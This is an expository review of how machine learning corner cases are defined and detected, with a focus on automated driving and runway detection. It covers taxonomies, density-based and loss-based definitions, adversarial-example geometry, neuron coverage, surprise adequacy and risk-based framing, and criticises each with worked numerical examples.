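Breitenstein and colleagues sorted corner cases in camera images into levels, from single pixels to sequences of events. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the levels are based on how complex the cases are to detect, and Heidecker and colleagues later extended the scheme to other sensors.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A few or many pixel values are outside the expected range | An overexposed image |
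| Domain | The whole scene looks different, but its contents are familiar | Fog |
| Object | The scene contains an unknown kind of object | An unfamiliar animal on the road |
| Scene | Known objects appear in an unusual number or place | A car parked on a pavement |
| Scenario | Events unfold in a new or dangerous way | A pedestrian steps out from behind a car |

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) objects that such lists do not scale, because nobody can describe in advance the endless variety of situations on the road. The examples also reflect what people find difficult, regardless of what a model has learned. One version of the list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have automated driving systems that operate only in traffic jams.

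Their alternative starts from the training data. A new image *x* with the correct label *y* is a corner case if:

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0

where *P* is the distribution of images and labels in the training data. As with distribution shifts, there are two types. A bear in an otherwise familiar street is a semantic corner case, and a familiar street in fog is a covariate one.

Most of the old levels fit into these two types. Pixel-level and domain-level cases become covariate, and object-level cases become semantic. A scene-level case, such as a car on the pavement, is a corner case only if the network's response depends on where objects are. Some dangerous scenarios fit neither type. For example, a driver should slow down near parked cars because children may run out from between them, but the training data may contain thousands of images of parked cars. Schmidt and colleagues leave such cases to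 future work on sequences of images.

Developers can also use the definition to choose which examples to add to the training data. However, "≈ 0" does not specify a threshold. Almost every new photograph is absent from the training data, so developers need a density estimate to apply the rule, and that estimate depends on the coordinates or features chosen for it. Another problem is that the formal definition of a semantic case requires part of the image to have almost no probability while the whole image has a substantial one, but an image cannot be more probable than one of its parts.

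### Fog and obstacles on the road

Schmidt and colleagues tested the approach on two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, which they trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather. Both networks assign a class to every pixel and can mark unknown objects. To detect covariate cases, they averaged U3HS's internal activations over each image and estimated the density of these averages with a mixture of normal distributions.

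This detector had an AUROC of at least 99% on Indian roads, simulated rain, real bad weather and A2D2, another driving dataset. Differences between cameras may have made some of these tests easier. The AUROC was only 84.5% on Cityscapes images with simulated fog. Averaging each network's uncertainty over all pixels worked much worse, with results between 9.5% and 70.2%.

The team then varied the fog and measured how well the areas that each network assigned to a class overlapped with the true ones.

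| Fog density | AUROC for detecting the fog | Overlap, Prior2Former | Overlap, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 98.5% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that light fog is hard to detect but does little harm. They report correlations above 0.9 between detection and performance, but these are based on three fog levels, and almost any two quantities that change steadily with fog will correlate over three levels.

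Their second test combined both types of corner case. They added the same fog to Lost and Found, a collection of images with obstacles on the road, and set each network's threshold so that it found 95% of the obstacle pixels. They then measured false alarms, the share of other pixels that the network flagged.

| Fog density | AUROC for detecting the fog | False alarms, U3HS | False alarms, Prior2Former |
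|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.005 | 60.5% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| 0.01 | 70.3% | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 88.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |

These results weaken the claim that light fog does little harm. The lightest fog caused the largest increase in U3HS's false alarms and was the hardest to detect, while Prior2Former's performance hardly changed. Both networks had the same training data, so a definition based only on training data cannot explain why the same foggy images were a problem for one and not the other.

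### Errors weighted by their relevance

Another definition uses the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. It multiplies the loss by a weight for relevance, because failing to detect a cyclist a few metres ahead matters more than missing one far away. An input *x* is a corner case if:

min over *ŷ* of Σ_*y* *p*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(*x*, *y*, *c*) · ℓ(*ŷ*, *y*) > τ

Here, *ŷ* is a possible prediction, *y* a possible correct label, ℓ the loss, *w* the weight, *c* the context of the task and τ a threshold. The condition is met when even the prediction with the lowest expected loss has an expected loss that is too high.

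Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the weight is 5 close to the runway and 1 farther away, and the threshold τ is 0.5. If the detector gives "runway" a probability of 60% in an image taken far from the runway, the expected loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. This is below τ, so the image is not a corner case. If it gives 85% in an image taken close to the runway, the expected loss is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. This is above τ, so the image is a corner case even though the detector's confidence is higher.

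During operation nobody knows the correct label, so the system has to use the model's own estimate of *p*(*y* | *x*). If the detector wrongly gives "no runway" a 99% probability on an approach to a snow-covered runway, the expected loss is only 0.05, so the definition misses a serious error.

Using the true probabilities causes the opposite problem. The remaining loss is then the part that no model could avoid, for instance when fog is so thick that the image could show either a runway or a field. But the definition is meant to find inputs that would improve the model if the training data contained more of them, and more images of such fog would not help. With labelled test data, a team can measure the actual loss, which does reveal confident errors.

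Schmidt and colleagues also object that the weights are ambiguous and that the result depends on a particular model. The first criticism applies to any measure of importance. Dependence on the model is partly an advantage, since the two networks in the fog experiment responded differently.

### Inputs close to an error

Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, define the corner cases of a classifier *f* as the inputs that it gets wrong after some small change δ:

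{*x* : *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ the label of *x*, for some δ with 0 < |δ| ≤ ε}

This set includes inputs the model misclassifies and correctly classified inputs near a boundary between two classes. Selecting these inputs resembles boundary-value testing, except that the boundaries are the model's own. The set covers narrow strips along those boundaries in two dimensions, but it can include nearly every input in high dimensions.

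The reason is a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose inputs have a standard normal distribution and a model is wrong on a share μ of them, with μ below one half. Then at least half of all inputs lie within this distance of an error:

−Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. For a model that is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, the distance is about 3.1.

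Suppose, for example, that the model fails whenever the first coordinate is above 3.09, which happens for 1 input in 1,000. Half of all inputs have a first coordinate above zero, so raising that coordinate by 3.09 turns each of them into an error. According to the theorem, no other arrangement of errors with the same overall frequency gives a larger median distance from an input to the nearest error.

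| Share of inputs the model gets wrong | Median distance to the nearest error, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 |

The bound is the same in any number of dimensions, but inputs are farther apart in higher dimensions. In two dimensions, two random inputs are on average 1.8 apart, so a change of 3.1 is large. In 3,072 dimensions, they are about 78 apart, and 3.1 is 4% of that. If ε is 3.1, at least half of all inputs are corner cases, and if ε is 5.4, about 99% are. These changes have to point in the right direction, though. In the simple case above, a random change of length 3.1 would typically move the first coordinate by only about 0.06, so the model would seem stable if tested with random noise.

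*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the theorem to image classifiers by adding normally distributed noise to photographs, which are not normally distributed themselves. In one of its calculations, a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a small colour photograph wrong. The copies are about 5.5 away from the original, but the nearest error is 0.23 away. A tester who set ε to 5.5 would call this photograph a corner case, although the classifier is right on 99% of its noisy copies.

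Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet approximately followed the relationship for linear classifiers. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". Those copies were at a distance of about 31 from the original, while a deliberate search found an image with the same wrong label at a distance of 0.19. Such deliberately altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

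### Errors on two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the effect on data with a known distribution. They trained a network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, to recognise which sphere each point came from. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

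They then searched for errors by taking random points and moving each one along the sphere it lay on, in directions that increased the network's loss. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

These errors are a problem for definitions based on rarity. They lie inside the support of the training distribution, and every point on the inner sphere has the same density and the same distance from the centre. A perfect measure of rarity would therefore give the errors the same score as the correctly classified points around them.

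With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although it could have missed some. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Three networks of very different sizes came close to the largest distance the theorem allows.

Errors are avoidable under the theorem, since a simpler network with unlimited training data learned to separate the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another nearly perfect classifier, which relies on distances becoming nearly equal in high dimension. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a distance threshold can link the inner points to each other and leave the outer ones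 isolated.

A given error rate also does not force errors to be as close to real images as it does to points on the spheres. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but was on average 6.59 away from them. A trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the spheres result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image recognition is impossible. By contrast, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result in which the geometry of the problem alone guarantees nearby errors, even for classifiers with no ordinary test errors.

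Under Ouyang and colleagues' definition, the number of corner cases therefore depends heavily on ε and on the model's training. Adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered inputs, has increased the distance to the nearest error without lowering the ordinary error rate. It can therefore remove many inputs from the set of corner cases without changing the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

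### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, applied this idea to neural networks. Its measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. DeepXplore searched for inputs that increased coverage, and Ouyang and colleagues report that it generated thousands of inputs that produced incorrect results.

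High coverage is weak evidence of thorough testing, because ordinary inputs can achieve it quickly. If each of 512 neurons responds to 10% of inputs independently, 50 random inputs will activate about 99.5% of the neurons, but they cover almost none of the 2^512 possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues in 2020, test sets designed for higher coverage found fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural.

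Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, instead compares a new input's activations with those of the training data. One version uses estimated density and the other uses distance, in four steps:

1. Record the activations of the new input *x* in a chosen layer.
2. Find the nearest training example from the same class, *x*_*a*, and measure its distance from *x*.
3. Find the example from any other class that is nearest to *x*_*a*, and measure the distance between those two.
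4. Divide the first distance by the second.

An input 3 away from its own class, where another class is 10 away, scores 3/10 = 0.3. An input 8 away from its own class, where another class is 4 away, scores 8/4 = 2. Unlike an ordinary nearest-neighbour score, this ratio depends on how close the other classes are.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that a single odd training image can keep a similar new image from being detected, as it can with the nearest-neighbour score. Their best variant replaces each neighbour with the average of several nearby examples (20 in their illustration) and measures both distances from the new input.

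| Test images | AUROC, original score | AUROC, average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Metal castings, some defective | 79.9% | 99.1% |

These results come from the last layer of each network and measure how well the score identifies misclassified images. Ouyang and colleagues' definition of corner cases also includes correctly classified images near a boundary, but these were counted as normal. The networks made few errors, which limits the evidence further. The network for castings classified 97.9% of 715 test images correctly, so its AUROC is based on about 15 errors.

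### How far measures of typicality agree

If different ways of measuring how unusual an input is gave the same ranking, the choice of definition would matter less. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five measures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each expresses a different idea of what makes an image typical:

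- Distance to the nearest error: changing the predicted class requires a large alteration.
- Retraining: the prediction stays almost the same after further training on other data.
- Agreement: many different models give similar predictions.
- Confidence: those models are on average very sure of their answers.
- Privacy: a model still classifies the image correctly when its training adds noise to hide the influence of individual examples.

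The five measures correlated strongly on all four datasets, except that distance and retraining did not on ImageNet. Agreement and confidence correlated most, which is unsurprising because they measure nearly the same thing.

About 400 people each looked at grids of nine images from one class and picked either the most or the least representative, and their choices correlated with every measure. People seem to recognise a misfit more consistently than a typical example. In a smaller study, 50 people who saw identical grids agreed 80% of the time on the worst image but only 27% on the best, where guessing would give 11%.

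However, Carlini and colleagues had already discarded unstable measures, so the agreement among the remaining five partly reflects this selection. One discarded measure used the size of a gradient, which shows how the loss responds to small changes to the model, and its results varied considerably between trained models. Another ranked images by when a network learned them, and the order changed with the network's design. All five remaining measures also depend on trained classifiers, so they could share blind spots.

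The measures disagreed on some images. In Fashion-MNIST, some images in the "shirt" class look like dresses or shorts. The models classified them confidently, but the images ranked low on distance, retraining and privacy, probably because the models had memorised them as exceptions. Among the handwritten digits, a "1" with serifs ranked low on privacy and high on the other measures. It belongs to a small but consistent group, which a team could represent better by collecting more examples. The models often classified ordinary "1"s confidently, even though these were easy to alter into another digit. An image can be an edge case by one measure and typical by another, and each result suggests a different remedy.

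Later work has added measures without settling on one. Agarwal (2022), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, found that images with a high variance of gradients were much harder to learn and more often corrupted or memorised. The score was also useful for ranking out-of-distribution images. *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality* (2023) points out that density rankings change with the features a network has learned, and treats this as a flaw to correct because it regards typicality as a property of the dataset itself. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates suggests that a density ranking cannot be a property of the dataset itself unless someone first justifies a choice of features.

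### Under-representation in the training data

For self-driving cars, Koopman proposes defining an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however often it occurs on the road. A common object such as a high-visibility vest can be an edge case if the developers avoided construction sites when collecting data. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently for this reason.

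A team can apply this definition before anything goes wrong by counting examples, but it first has to decide what to count and how many examples are enough. The data may contain many people, poles and stop signs but no worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In high dimension, almost every exact combination is missing, so almost any input could count as under-represented. Defining corner cases as rare combinations has the same problem.

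Koopman also claims that when a self-driving car with no equipment defect makes a mistake, it has "by definition" encountered an edge case. In his view, the mistake shows that the system had too little training on something. He expects objections, but thinks they are really about whether better training is possible.

The second claim is circular if the only evidence of too little training is the mistake itself, because no observation could then contradict it. Suppose people had wrongly labelled thousands of misty approaches "no runway". The detector would fail in mist because it had learned from many bad examples, yet one could still say that it had too few good ones. Koopman himself cites a report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, but the attempt did not work. As long as the cars keep making the mistake, one can call them under-trained on school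 buses, however many examples they receive.

The spheres provide a clearer test. The training points were spread evenly, so the regions where the network failed were no less represented than the rest of the sphere. Even if 50 million points are far too few for 500 dimensions, under-representation would not explain which points the network got wrong, because the regions it classified correctly would be under-represented too.

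### What a definition by failure cannot do

A team also cannot use a definition based on failure to decide beforehand what to test. To find out whether an approach in light snow is a corner case, the team has to test the detector on it and compare the result with the correct answer. The team can use measures such as surprise adequacy to pick promising inputs earlier, but these predict failures imperfectly.

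Retraining changes which inputs count as corner cases, so progress can also look greater than it is. Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 10,000 approaches, and the team keeps these as its corner cases, then trains a new version that is equally accurate but whose errors are unrelated to the old version's. On average, the new version will fail on only one of the 100 old cases, so the success rate on them rises from 0% to 99%. But it will also fail on about 99 approaches outside that list. A team can avoid this mistake by also testing each version on a new random sample.

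A model's failures are still useful for choosing what data to collect and for checking that a known problem does not return. Defining corner cases by the training data makes the classification more stable, because retraining on the same data does not change the definition. However, Schmidt and colleagues' density estimate uses the network's activations, so its results can also change with retraining.

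### Risk instead of rarity

Koopman's main reply to arguments about what counts as rare is that risk matters more than frequency when lives depend on a system. Risk combines how often a situation occurs, how likely the system is to fail in it and how much harm a failure would cause. With illustrative figures for the runway detector, the rarest situation can carry the greatest risk:

| Situation | Occurrences per million approaches | Chance of failure | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
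|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misty midday | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Snow on the runway | 100 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Lorry on the runway | 1 | 50% | 100 | 50 |

Only the chance of failure depends on the model. A team can estimate the other two numbers from records and expert knowledge before the detector exists, and plan its tests around the lorry. Defining corner cases by risk therefore avoids part of the circularity. It can also identify dangers that are common in the training data, such as parked cars that may hide a child. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, takes a similar approach. Rahmani and colleagues note that it aims to reduce unknown hazardous scenarios by identifying the conditions that trigger them, and that it sets no numerical limit for edge cases.

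The frequency of very rare events is difficult to estimate. Koopman compares severe crashes to the jackpot in Powerball, an American lottery, where the chance of winning is about 1 in 292 million. A million tickets will almost certainly include no jackpot winner, so someone who relied on them could conclude that the jackpot does not exist. He estimates that the chance of dying in a car crash during one mile of driving is about the same as that of winning the jackpot with three tickets.

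Rare events can also be frequent when taken together. If there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation and each occurs once in 100 million km, a fleet will meet one of them every 10,000 km on average. Removing ten kinds would hardly change that figure. Koopman therefore doubts that developers can train for enough of these kinds in the foreseeable future.

Robotaxi companies partly compensate with remote assistants, who help when a car meets a situation it cannot handle. The car must first detect that it needs help. Koopman considers this problem far from solved, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.
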